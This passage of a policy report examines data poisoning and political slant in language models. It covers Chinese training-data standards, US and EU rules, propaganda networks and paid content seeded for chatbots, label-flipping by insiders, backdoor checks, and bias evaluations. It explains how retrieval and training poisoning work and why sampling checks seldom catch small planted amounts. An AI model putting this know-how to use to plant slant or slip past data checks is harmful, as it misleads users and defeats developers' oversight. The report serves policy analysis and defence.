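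Three days is too short to retrain a model, so the chatbots almost certainly found these articles through web search. Chinese media call this "AI poisoning", and the ministry's definition of data poisoning covers both training and retrieval, but the demonstration is evidence only about retrieval. It was also an easy test, because the wristband was invented and there was little or no other information about it online.

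Some providers sell placement in chatbots' recommendations. According to China Media Project, which draws on Chinese news reports, a three-month subscription costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among a chatbot's top three recommendations. The chatbots most vulnerable to this manipulation reportedly drew heavily on social platforms, where publishing is easy.

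China can deal with much of this as ordinary commercial fraud. In *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, Ge (2026) argues that existing rules on false publicity, advertisement labelling and unfair competition apply. Ge would judge each practice by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. A court could apply those tests without deciding whether an answer is ideologically acceptable. The practice continued after it was exposed, and in August 2026 Caixin Global still described the risk as growing sharply.

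### The measures and the three standards

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require developers to take their training data from lawful sources and work to make it more truthful, accurate and diverse. Their services must also uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national and civic virtues. Chen (2025) writes in *AI也可能被“投毒”*, an article in a Chinese science weekly, that the measures and the Data Security Law brought training data under regulation. The experts Chen quotes say that keeping the data clean still depends on developers' own filtering, monitoring and tracing.

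Three national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation, all in force since 1 November 2025, set out the detailed rules. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), GB/T 45654, covers the whole service. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), GB/T 45652, covers training data, and *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), GB/T 45674, covers labelling. The "T" means they are recommended standards, but the services standard is meant to support the registration and testing of chatbots that can influence public opinion, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, alongside state laboratories and a police research institute.

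### What the 5 per cent limit covers

The best-known rule is a 5 per cent limit on "illegal and unhealthy" information, which the services standard applies to each source rather than to the whole dataset. Before collecting from a source, the developer takes a random sample and must not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. After collection, the developer samples the data from that source and must leave that data out of training if it fails the same test. The developer must still filter all the remaining data, and other limits apply later.

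| What the developer or assessor checks | Sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random; no size set | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Safety labels | Every item | Batch is void if over 5% fail |
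| The model's answers | At least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content in four groups. The first group is eight kinds that violate the core socialist values. These include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and separatism, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. The other three groups are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of people's rights, including their privacy, so a site could fail even if it contained nothing political.

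Whether data passes can depend on what counts as a "source". The services standard counts a single web domain as a source, but also a data supplier or an open dataset. A domain devoted to banned politics would fail by itself. If the same domain made up 1 per cent of an open dataset, the dataset could pass, leaving only the filter to remove the banned material. The training-data standard favours the broader meaning, because under it each source should supply at least 1 per cent of the data of its type, such as text in one language. At most 100 sources of each type could meet that condition, so a crawl of millions of domains presumably has to count as one source.

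Sampling is also a weak defence against small amounts of planted text. At the ministry's own figure of 0.01 per cent, a manual sample of 4,000 items would contain on average

4,000 × 0.0001 = 0.4

planted items. About two samples in three would contain none, since 0.9999^4,000 ≈ 0.67. A sample that did contain one could still pass, because the rule tolerates 160 unacceptable items. These checks can show whether a dataset is broadly acceptable, but they are very unlikely to reveal a careful attack.

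### Records and foreign text

The training-data standard requires developers to record the web address of each page they collect, or the contract or licence for data from a supplier. If another AI model generated fine-tuning data, they must record the model's provider, its version and the date. They must also keep training batches separate and marked so that they can trace the contents. These records would help a developer remove a poisoned source or identify which model generated a suspicious set of answers.

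Developers who use foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion within the same batch, but the standard gives no number. According to a translator's note to the services standard, the word for "foreign" means outside mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

Mixing would dilute text that a foreign propagandist had planted, but it would dilute honest foreign reporting as well. Suppose that foreign sources hold 1,000 pages on the river treaty, 30 per cent of which repeat the official view, and domestic sources hold another 1,000, of which 90 per cent do. Using both sets raises the official share to

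(300 + 900) / 2,000 = 60 per cent.

The rule applies to batches and not to subjects, so the real effect on any one topic could be larger or smaller.

### Rules for labellers

The labelling standard lists data poisoning among the risks it addresses, and its controls would have made several of the attacks in section 6 harder. Labellers must complete training and pass an exam before starting work. One person writes or judges an answer and another reviews it. An arbitrator settles disagreements, and a supervisor checks samples of everyone's work. The system must log what each user does, and people who leave lose their access.

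A second 5 per cent rule, separate from the one for web sources, applies to labels that teach a model to handle risky requests safely. A reviewer must approve each of these labels, and the whole batch is void if more than 5 per cent fail. For ordinary labels, the batch is void if a spot check finds illegal or unhealthy content, but if it finds only inaccuracies, the work must be redone.

Such checks would catch a labeller who departs from the instructions, but they also make all labellers apply the same instructions. The rules for safety labels must include examples that teach labellers to give "positively guiding" answers to risky questions. The standard's published examples are harmless, such as declining to help with pirated software. But the approved answer to a political question would have to avoid everything on the same list of forbidden content, and if two honest labellers disagreed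 about it, the arbitrator would decide.

### Human-like services

Rules for AI services that imitate human personalities took effect in July 2026. This report relies on the December 2025 draft for their provisions on training data, and the final wording may differ. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), providers were to use datasets that conform to the core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture. They were also to prevent data poisoning and tampering, check synthetic data and keep data sources traceable.

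### Protection and political control

The official case for combining these aims relies on a broad idea of security, in which hostile text in a corpus can weaken the state just as a false medical record can harm a patient. On this view, one inspection system should deal with both. Zhang, the professor who gave the Tibetan example, adds that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of the data in large models worldwide, so Chinese developers rely on machine-translated or synthetic text of lower quality. He wants more domestic data and criminal penalties for deliberate data poisoning.

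Critics think talk of poisoning helps justify censorship. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, accepts that consumers face real harm but says officials have often used real harms to defend excessive restrictions. It regards the political bias the state requires in Chinese models as the more insidious manipulation. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that the standards reflect leaders' concern about output the Party finds objectionable.

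The texts support the critics' view of the rules' priorities. The training-data standard only recommends that developers look for poisoned data, and its assessment scheme makes this check optional, while the 5 per cent limit and the content filter are compulsory. However, source records, an assessment of whether the data is truthful and, under the services standard, regular checks for backdoors are also compulsory. An assessor confirms that the developer has a method for finding backdoors and has kept records of using it, which does not prove that the method works.

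The recommended check also describes poisoning narrowly. Its two examples are an attack that degrades the whole model (an availability attack) and one that makes the model fail on particular inputs (a backdoor). A general slant fits neither. The standards deal with political slant mainly through the list of forbidden content, which targets slant against the government but not in its favor. A source full of articles praising the government would pass easily unless an inspector classed its claims as false, while one full of articles attacking the government might fail even if every claim was accurate, because the list includes harm to the national image.

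A developer also cannot comply by making the model refuse all political questions. The developer must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs. In tests with 300 or more questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The model therefore has to discuss the political system in terms that an assessor will accept.

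### Are the rules enforced?

The standards rely heavily on developers assessing themselves, or on outside assessors who read the developers' records. CSET says it is unclear how far companies will comply while they are rushing to release new models. It also says China's standards body has become less transparent. For example, the government issued the labelling standard in April 2025, but CSET had seen no public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specification*.

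These doubts about compliance don't show that companies ignore the rules. Published penalties for poor training data, or a list of models that failed the tests, would be better evidence of whether they do. The behaviour of the finished models is less direct evidence, because a model's answers could match the official line even if its developer hadn't met the data standards.

### How slanted are Chinese-built models?

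The most prominent measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST. In 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers that matched Party narratives as the US models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate of such answers for one model, DeepSeek V3.1, at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese.

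A later CAISI evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. NIST reports that Kimi matched Party talking points in about 26 per cent of its answers in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and rarely in Spanish or Arabic. Its rate in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, an earlier DeepSeek model. If the two evaluations used the same scale, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored less than half as high as R1-0528, its predecessor, so slant can vary a good deal between models built under the same government.

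CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its evaluation. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that CAISI's report called the models "adversary AI" and followed a White House plan that asked for tests of the models' alignment with state narratives. The results also depend on someone's judgment of which Party claims were misleading. The difference between languages is harder to attribute to the evaluators' politics. Messing's replication also found a DeepSeek model more favourable to China than its rivals.

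### Data, later training or filters?

None of these measurements shows which part of the process caused the slant. Training data is a likely contributor, because much Chinese web text repeats official wording. Kimi's slant is strong in Chinese and faint in Spanish, which fits this explanation but would also occur if the developer had concentrated its safety training on Chinese. The services standard requires test questions in every language the service supports, so a company that offers its chatbot mainly in Chinese has little reason to correct the Spanish answers.

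A gap between a model's answers in different languages does not by itself show that China's rules are responsible either. Waight and colleagues found such a gap in American models, which those rules did not shape. Comparing a Chinese and an American model's answers to the same question in the same language is a better way to measure what Chinese developers add. CAISI made that kind of comparison, but it measures the combined effect of data, fine-tuning and preference training.

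Later training is the more natural explanation for the official phrases in DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers. The standards encourage this kind of training by calling for developers to fine-tune on approved safety answers. The services standard also calls for filtering, with a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and screening of what users type. Filters can block a question or delete an answer in the company's own app, but they are separate from the model's weights, so they don't apply when somebody downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere.

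Researchers could separate these causes by asking the same questions, in several languages, of three versions of one model: the base model, the finished weights and the company's app. A slant in the base model would come from pretraining data. A change in the finished weights would come from later training, and any further change in the app would come from filters or standing instructions. This test is feasible only for models whose developers release the base model.

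## How do the United States, the European Union and other governments control training data?

Governments control training data with four main kinds of rule: limits on who may hold data or move it abroad, and requirements that developers disclose what they trained on, protect it against tampering, or keep certain views out of a model. The American and European rules in force in late 2026 do little about propaganda planted on public web pages. Lawmakers wrote most of them to address spying, copyright, discrimination or the politics of chatbots' answers, and the European article that requires defences against data poisoning does not apply yet.

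| Rule | Does it reach training data? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on bulk sensitive data | Only sensitive personal data and some government-related data | In force since April 2025 |
| US order on "woke AI" and its implementing memo | Mainly outputs; agencies may also ask about training | In force; the memo expires in December 2027 unless renewed |
| US federal purchasing clause for AI | Training and outputs, but the government tests outputs | In effect since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking still to come |
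| California's training-data law | Yes, through disclosure | In effect since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, article 53 | Yes, through disclosure | Enforceable since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, articles 10 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### Restricting who may hold or move data

The main American rule of this kind is the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to certain government-related data or to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The rule's definition of sensitive personal data covers health and financial records, precise locations, biometric and genetic data, and identifiers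 such as account numbers. The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026 (eCFR, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*).

The US Department of Justice wants to stop foreign governments from using American data to track, blackmail or profile Americans. *Data Security Program* (2025), the department's set of answers to common questions, explains that its rule covers foreign access to American data, "not the other way around". A Chinese company could therefore sell an American developer a million slanted example answers without breaking the rule.

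The rule mentions training in an example about leaks. In the example, an American subsidiary of a company based in one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and licenses it to its parent. The licence is illegal because the subsidiary knew, or should have known, that the parent could extract the health data by asking the chatbot questions. Its legality does not depend on what the chatbot has learned to say about politics.

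The rule mostly doesn't cover public text. Its definition of sensitive personal data excludes anything lawfully available in widely distributed media, as well as "informational materials", which include publications and news wire feeds, according to eCFR's *Information or informational materials*. A developer can therefore crawl the websites of RT or the *People's Daily* without triggering the rule.

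The rule covers labelling contracts only in some cases. If a contractor in China would see bulk health records, the developer has to follow federal security requirements. If the contractor only compares pairs of answers about the river treaty, the rule does not apply because there is no sensitive data, even if that one firm does all the developer's labelling in a language.

The EU's and Russia's data transfer rules also don't control who can write the text that a crawler collects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts exports of personal data to protect privacy, and Russia has required companies since 2015 to store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia.

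### Keeping out Chinese models

Governments also restrict whose models they use. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. The defence authorisation law that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services on behalf of US agencies, sets the conditions for many other federal purchases. In 2026, it weakened the preference for American models in its draft AI clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. The June draft replaced some of the sourcing limits with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed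 AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause still contains requirements on foreign control. Contractors do not have to pass these requirements on to developers of fully open models, who publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The exemption does not cover models with published weights but unpublished data, which include most of the well-known Chinese open models. This distinction is reasonable for data security because outsiders can search published data for planted text.

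A government that excludes Chinese models can still buy models whose training data shows Chinese influence. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generated some of the training text for Olmo 3, an American model, and Waight and colleagues found Chinese state wording in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A purchasing rule based on where the developer is incorporated would allow all of these models.

### Requiring disclosure

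California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain and when the developer collected them. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed any data, used synthetic data, or cleaned and modified the data, and for what purpose. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that the disclosures would reveal trade secrets.

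Because the law requires only a high-level summary, a developer might describe billions of pages as publicly available web data. A researcher would learn almost nothing about planted content from that description. The developer's answers about modification and synthetic data could be more useful because they concern curation.

Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a similar requirement for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers every stage from pretraining to preference training. Developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 per cent of domains their own crawlers scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer.

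If a developer's crawler had collected 40,000 pages from the English Pravda site, the site would probably appear on that list, since most websites contribute far fewer. But a developer who got the same pages from Common Crawl could apparently name only the archive. The list would also not reveal comments planted on a newspaper's pages, because it would show only the newspaper's domain. A domain's presence on the list also does not prove that its text survived the filters. The EU designed the summary largely to help copyright holders check whether developers had used their work, and a list of domains is more useful for that than for finding propaganda.

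The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the European disclosure rule much stronger than the Californian one, which sets no penalty of its own.

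Even a rough summary of a model's training data could help after somebody discovers a poisoned dataset, because it would show which other models might have learned from it. Staheli, a computer security specialist at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, makes this argument in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Staheli warns that many American developers use the same few web crawls, so censorship or poisoning that affects one crawl could spread to models that appear independent.

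She cites only Common Crawl's home page for the overlap, and that page does not show how much text the companies share. Olmo 3 depends heavily on Common Crawl, so the concern is well founded for at least one developer. The summaries that commercial developers publish under article 53 could show how far the concern applies to them.

### Requiring protection against tampering

Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, grading students or deciding who gets credit. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training dataset ("data poisoning") and on the pre-trained components they build on ("model poisoning").

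Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A consistent slant in accounts of the river treaty would probably not count as such a bias unless it affected how the system treated people from one side of the river.

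EU lawmakers have postponed these duties, which include the AI Act's most specific requirement on data poisoning. They will apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, it will not automatically cover chatbots. A system intended to influence how people vote is on the high-risk list, but a general chatbot that happens to influence voters is not high-risk for that reason alone. For the most powerful general-purpose models, article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity and an assessment of serious risks to society. The Commission can already enforce this article. An introductory passage in the act mentions securing datasets as one way to protect such models, which would help against a hacker who alters stored preference labels. It is less clear that article 55 requires a developer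 to look for slanted articles that the crawler collected in the usual way.

The United States has no equivalent general requirement. The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners is voluntary. GSA's purchasing clause places limited duties on federal contractors. According to FedScoop, they must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly increases bias in a model's outputs or makes the model less truthful. They must also use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. Contractors can report only changes they notice, so a slant already in the data when training began would not trigger a report.

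### Prescribing what models may say

President Trump's July 2025 Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan answers that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market, so it applies only to what agencies buy.

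The neutrality principle would not cover most attacks on AI training pipelines. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements, and a developer whose model absorbed a foreign propagandist's articles would not have done so intentionally. The model might still fail the truth-seeking test if the articles made it state falsehoods. The ban also exempts partisan judgements that users ask for or can readily find out about. Companies can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, so the principle may permit a slant that a company discloses but not one that it hides.

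Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out how agencies should apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending. His memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- the policy on acceptable use;
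- a summary document about the model, the system or its data;
- guidance for users;
- a way to report answers that break the principles.

None of these has to identify the training data in any detail. An agency that wants more assurance may ask what the developer did during pretraining and later training to make answers factual. It may also ask for the results of bias tests, whether any training took place outside the United States, and what changes were made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That last question would cover the EU's AI Act and California's laws as well as Chinese content rules.

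The memo required agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and expires two years after its issue. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication *Lawfare*, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor's own tests could miss a slant that its staff share or never thought to look for.

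Later purchasing rules add some government checks. The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the principles. Officials can also ask about training, evaluation and content filters, depending on the risk.

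GSA, by contrast, softened its wording. Its June draft listed training-data selection and fine-tuning among the ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The draft also required contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles. After industry complaints, GSA dropped the ban on embedding ideological judgements from the final clause. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. Contractors can meet that standard, but nobody could guarantee that a model trained on trillions of words had no ideological content.

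The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Officials could use it to reject a model for a position they dislike, whatever its training data contained. The tests would also probably miss a backdoor unless the testers used its trigger.

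The EU restricts some political sources, though its rules do not set a political line for chatbots in this way. Since March 2022 it has banned the distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The ban applies to broadcasters, internet providers and online platforms, and does not mention AI training. A developer might still remove the outlets' content from its training data to be safe.

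### Domestic models and national corpora

Russia presents domestic training as a matter of sovereignty. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin complained that Western models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and called their dominance in Russia unacceptable. China has made a similar complaint about Western perspectives. Putin's complaint is partly plausible, but a Russian-trained model would learn from far more text published by media that the Russian government controls.

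Domestic developers may also build on foreign models. Yandex, one of Russia's two leading AI developers, said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Further training on Russian text changes such a model but does not erase everything it learned from the data Alibaba chose. A country that wants control over the whole corpus has to pay for pretraining from scratch.

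Norway's National Library receives copies of the country's publications under a legal deposit law and has digitised much of its collection. With Norwegian universities, it tested whether copyrighted material improved language models in Norwegian. Adding books and newspapers generally helped, although fiction on its own seemed to make the models worse. The aim was to improve the models' Norwegian and secure fair terms for authors, not to protect against propaganda. But because the library has to collect publications from across the political spectrum, its corpus is also broader than one a ministry would be likely to choose.

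Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in 2025, along with its training data sources and code. Its developers excluded pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if the pages were crawled before the opt-out. This may leave a larger share of unreliable news in the training data, because reputable news sites opt out more often than unreliable ones. The developers would have to correct for this by filtering the data or licensing newspapers.

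### Which attacks would the rules stop?

The table compares the rules with four routes into a model. "State" here means a government that uses its own media or gives orders to a developer. The last row covers a corpus that an authority limits to material it has approved, which combines restricted access with prescribed content.

| Type of rule | Open web | Supplier | Insider | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
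| Restrict who holds or moves data | Leaves it open, since anyone can still publish | Keeps some foreign firms away from sensitive data | Limits access for some staff linked to listed countries | Can exclude a foreign state's models, but not its text in other models |
| Require disclosure | Identifies some large sources, but not planted passages | Can reveal purchased or synthetic data | Does little unless the insider's changes are recorded | Can expose heavy use of state media |
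| Require protection against tampering | Can lead to better filters, which still pass fluent propaganda | Gives good protection if checks go topic by topic | Gives good protection through logs and second reviewers | Does little if the state owns the source or commands the developer |
| Prescribe content | May expose a broad slant in the answers | May expose slanted labels, judged by the official standard | Same as for suppliers | Counters disapproved views and protects approved ones |
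| Approve the whole corpus | Closes it to outsiders | Leaves approved suppliers | Gives the selectors more influence | Gives the controlling state the most influence |

Protection against tampering is the most useful type of protection against suppliers and insiders, because the developer can keep records of their work. It is also the type lawmakers have done the least to require so far. The EU's specific duty to provide it will not apply for a year or more and covers only high-risk systems, while the American guidance is voluntary. China is an exception, because its standards require training and checks for labellers.

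No type of rule can keep dishonest writers on the open web out of training data without also keeping out honest ones. Disclosure rules let developers keep using the open web but make some of their sources visible. Rules that prescribe content also allow its use, but let an official judge the result. The comment attack that Graf and colleagues simulated would break none of the training-data rules described here, and neither would the developer who collected the comments, provided that the required summary was accurate.

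### Why data localisation does not clean the web

Data localisation means requiring organisations to keep data within a country's borders. It can protect a hospital's records from a foreign court or intelligence service, because the organisation controls every copy. But public web pages are already available everywhere, and localisation does not stop propaganda on them from influencing a model. If a propagandist publishes the surrender story and a French developer crawls it, the story has the same effect on the model whether the developer stores the copy in Paris or Virginia, because the text was altered before the developer collected it.

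Blocking foreign websites is a stronger measure than localisation, but it would still miss a lot of foreign state content. A foreign government can publish through a domestic domain, pay a domestic contractor or post comments under a domestic newspaper's articles. Most of the pages that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state wording, for example, were not on known government or news sites. A developer who rejected all foreign sources would also lose independent reporting from abroad, which is often the main alternative to a domestic government's own account.

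Localisation is more useful in the later stages of training. A country could require preference data for public-sector chatbots to stay on domestic servers, accessible only to vetted staff. That would make it harder for a foreign hacker to alter the labels and easier for investigators to seize the records afterwards. It would not help if the vetted staff were biased, or if a minister told them which answers to prefer.

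### Who controls an approved corpus?

A smaller corpus with a list of approved sources keeps out strangers, who can no longer add text simply by publishing it. Suppose that 1,000 web pages discuss the river treaty and 300 of them repeat the official view. An approved corpus contains 100 of these pages in the same proportion, so the official share is 30 per cent in both. A propagandist then publishes 50 more official articles. On the open web, the share rises to

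(300 + 50) / (1,000 + 50) ≈ 33 per cent,

while the approved corpus does not change. If the corpus's controller admits the same 50 articles, its official share rises to

(30 + 50) / (100 + 50) ≈ 53 per cent.

The controller of an approved corpus can also remove the 70 pages that dispute the official view, which nobody could do on the open web without cooperation from their publishers or a censor. The controller therefore influences both the number and share of texts on each side, while outsiders have little influence over either.

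Staheli considers Chinese developers' control over their data an advantage, because American developers depend on shared crawls that others can poison. This is probably right about outside attacks, but the same control makes it easier for the Chinese government to decide what models learn about Chinese politics. A Western ministry with an approved corpus would have similar power.

The rules for admitting sources to a corpus therefore matter more than which country the corpus comes from. A legal deposit law gives librarians little discretion over what they receive, although someone still has to choose what goes into training. Outsiders could detect political selection if there were a published list of sources, recorded reasons for each removal and a right of appeal for rejected publishers. A secret list chosen by the government would protect equally well against foreign commenters, but the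 public could not find out what else it excluded.

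## What separates infiltration from bias and from policy?

Infiltration, bias and policy differ in how a slant got into the model, which you can't tell from its answers alone. A chatbot that calls a river treaty a surrender may have learned this from planted pages, from ordinary web pages whose writers mostly hold that view, or from a rule its developer openly follows. Four questions help distinguish these cases: did someone intend to change the model, did they conceal what they did, did they have authority to change the data, and how did their actions affect the answers?

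### Where the tests come from

Specialists in propaganda have faced a similar problem, because advertisers and governments also try to change people's minds. The European Union defines foreign information manipulation as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated (EU DisinfoLab, 2023). The definition concerns what people do more than what they say, so an accurate article could be part of an operation.

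In *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (2023), Yadav, Riedl and colleagues judge an operation by the openness of its origins, the quality of its content and what it asks people to do. An operation must meet all three criteria, so one that spreads true information from a hidden source is unacceptable. They also ask whether the operators have a "legitimate right" to target their audience. They apply these criteria to the American campaign for the invasion of Iraq, and note that the US military later secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print articles written by American troops.

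This work uses intent, concealment and authority as criteria. Content quality is less useful here, because judging material about a disputed treaty would require first deciding who is right about the treaty. The poisoning literature defines authority more precisely, by whether a change defeats the purposes of the model's owner. A labeller, for example, may judge answers only by the developer's instructions.

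| Case | Intent to change models | Concealment | Authority | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda network built for crawlers | Likely, but inferred | Yes; nobody has disclosed who pays for it | Over its own sites only | Shown through retrieval, not training |
| State news picked up by ordinary crawling | None known | Partial; readers cannot easily tell which articles are scripted | Yes, under national law | Likely, with experimental support |
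| Labeller who flips labels | Yes | Yes | No | Often small until flipped labels outnumber honest ones on a topic |
| Government rule on model content | Yes | None, if the rule is public | Yes, under national law | Likely, but hard to separate from that of the data |

### Where they disagree

Only the labeller clearly fails the first three tests, and the labeller may have no effect. The best evidence of an effect concerns state news, whose publishers probably weren't thinking about models. A developer who wants to correct a slant should therefore start with the effect, while an investigator who wants to know whether anyone is to blame should start with intent and concealment.

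Authority is the hardest test to apply to the open web. The Pravda network's operators may publish what they like on their own sites, and the developer chose to collect it. The same is true of website owners who feed disguised, faulty text to AI crawlers, even though they intend to damage models. A commenter has permission to post on a newspaper's page, but that permission presumably doesn't extend to influencing a chatbot. In all these cases, the developer never agreed to the purpose of the text, though developers rarely ask website owners before collecting it.

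Yadav and colleagues observe that it is rarely clear whether an influence operation changed what people did. Models are easier to study because a researcher can ask one the same question a thousand times, but the researcher still needs a baseline to compare the answers with.

### The companies' own evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI both published evaluations of political bias in late 2025. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

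Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) treats neutrality as symmetry and tests it with paired prompts. A tester might ask a model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and then for the Republicans', and check whether both answers are equally deep and well supported. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The comparison was not quite equal, because the Claude models had standing instructions that asked for balance, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

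Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs they both judged, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs passed. Two judges who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree

0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent

of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

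OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) compares answers with the company's own written standard for its models. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five wordings for each of 100 topics, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage, amplifying the user's stance or presenting political opinions as its own. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors'. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero.

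OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers on non-political subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in 100 were political, up to 1 per cent of political answers could be biased under this estimate. The evaluation also excluded web search, so it could not have detected a chatbot repeating Pravda articles it had retrieved.

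### Asking the public

In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall objects that both companies used their own models as judges. A model may not detect a slant that it shares, and the public has little reason to trust a company that evaluates its own models. Hall and two colleagues instead asked Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

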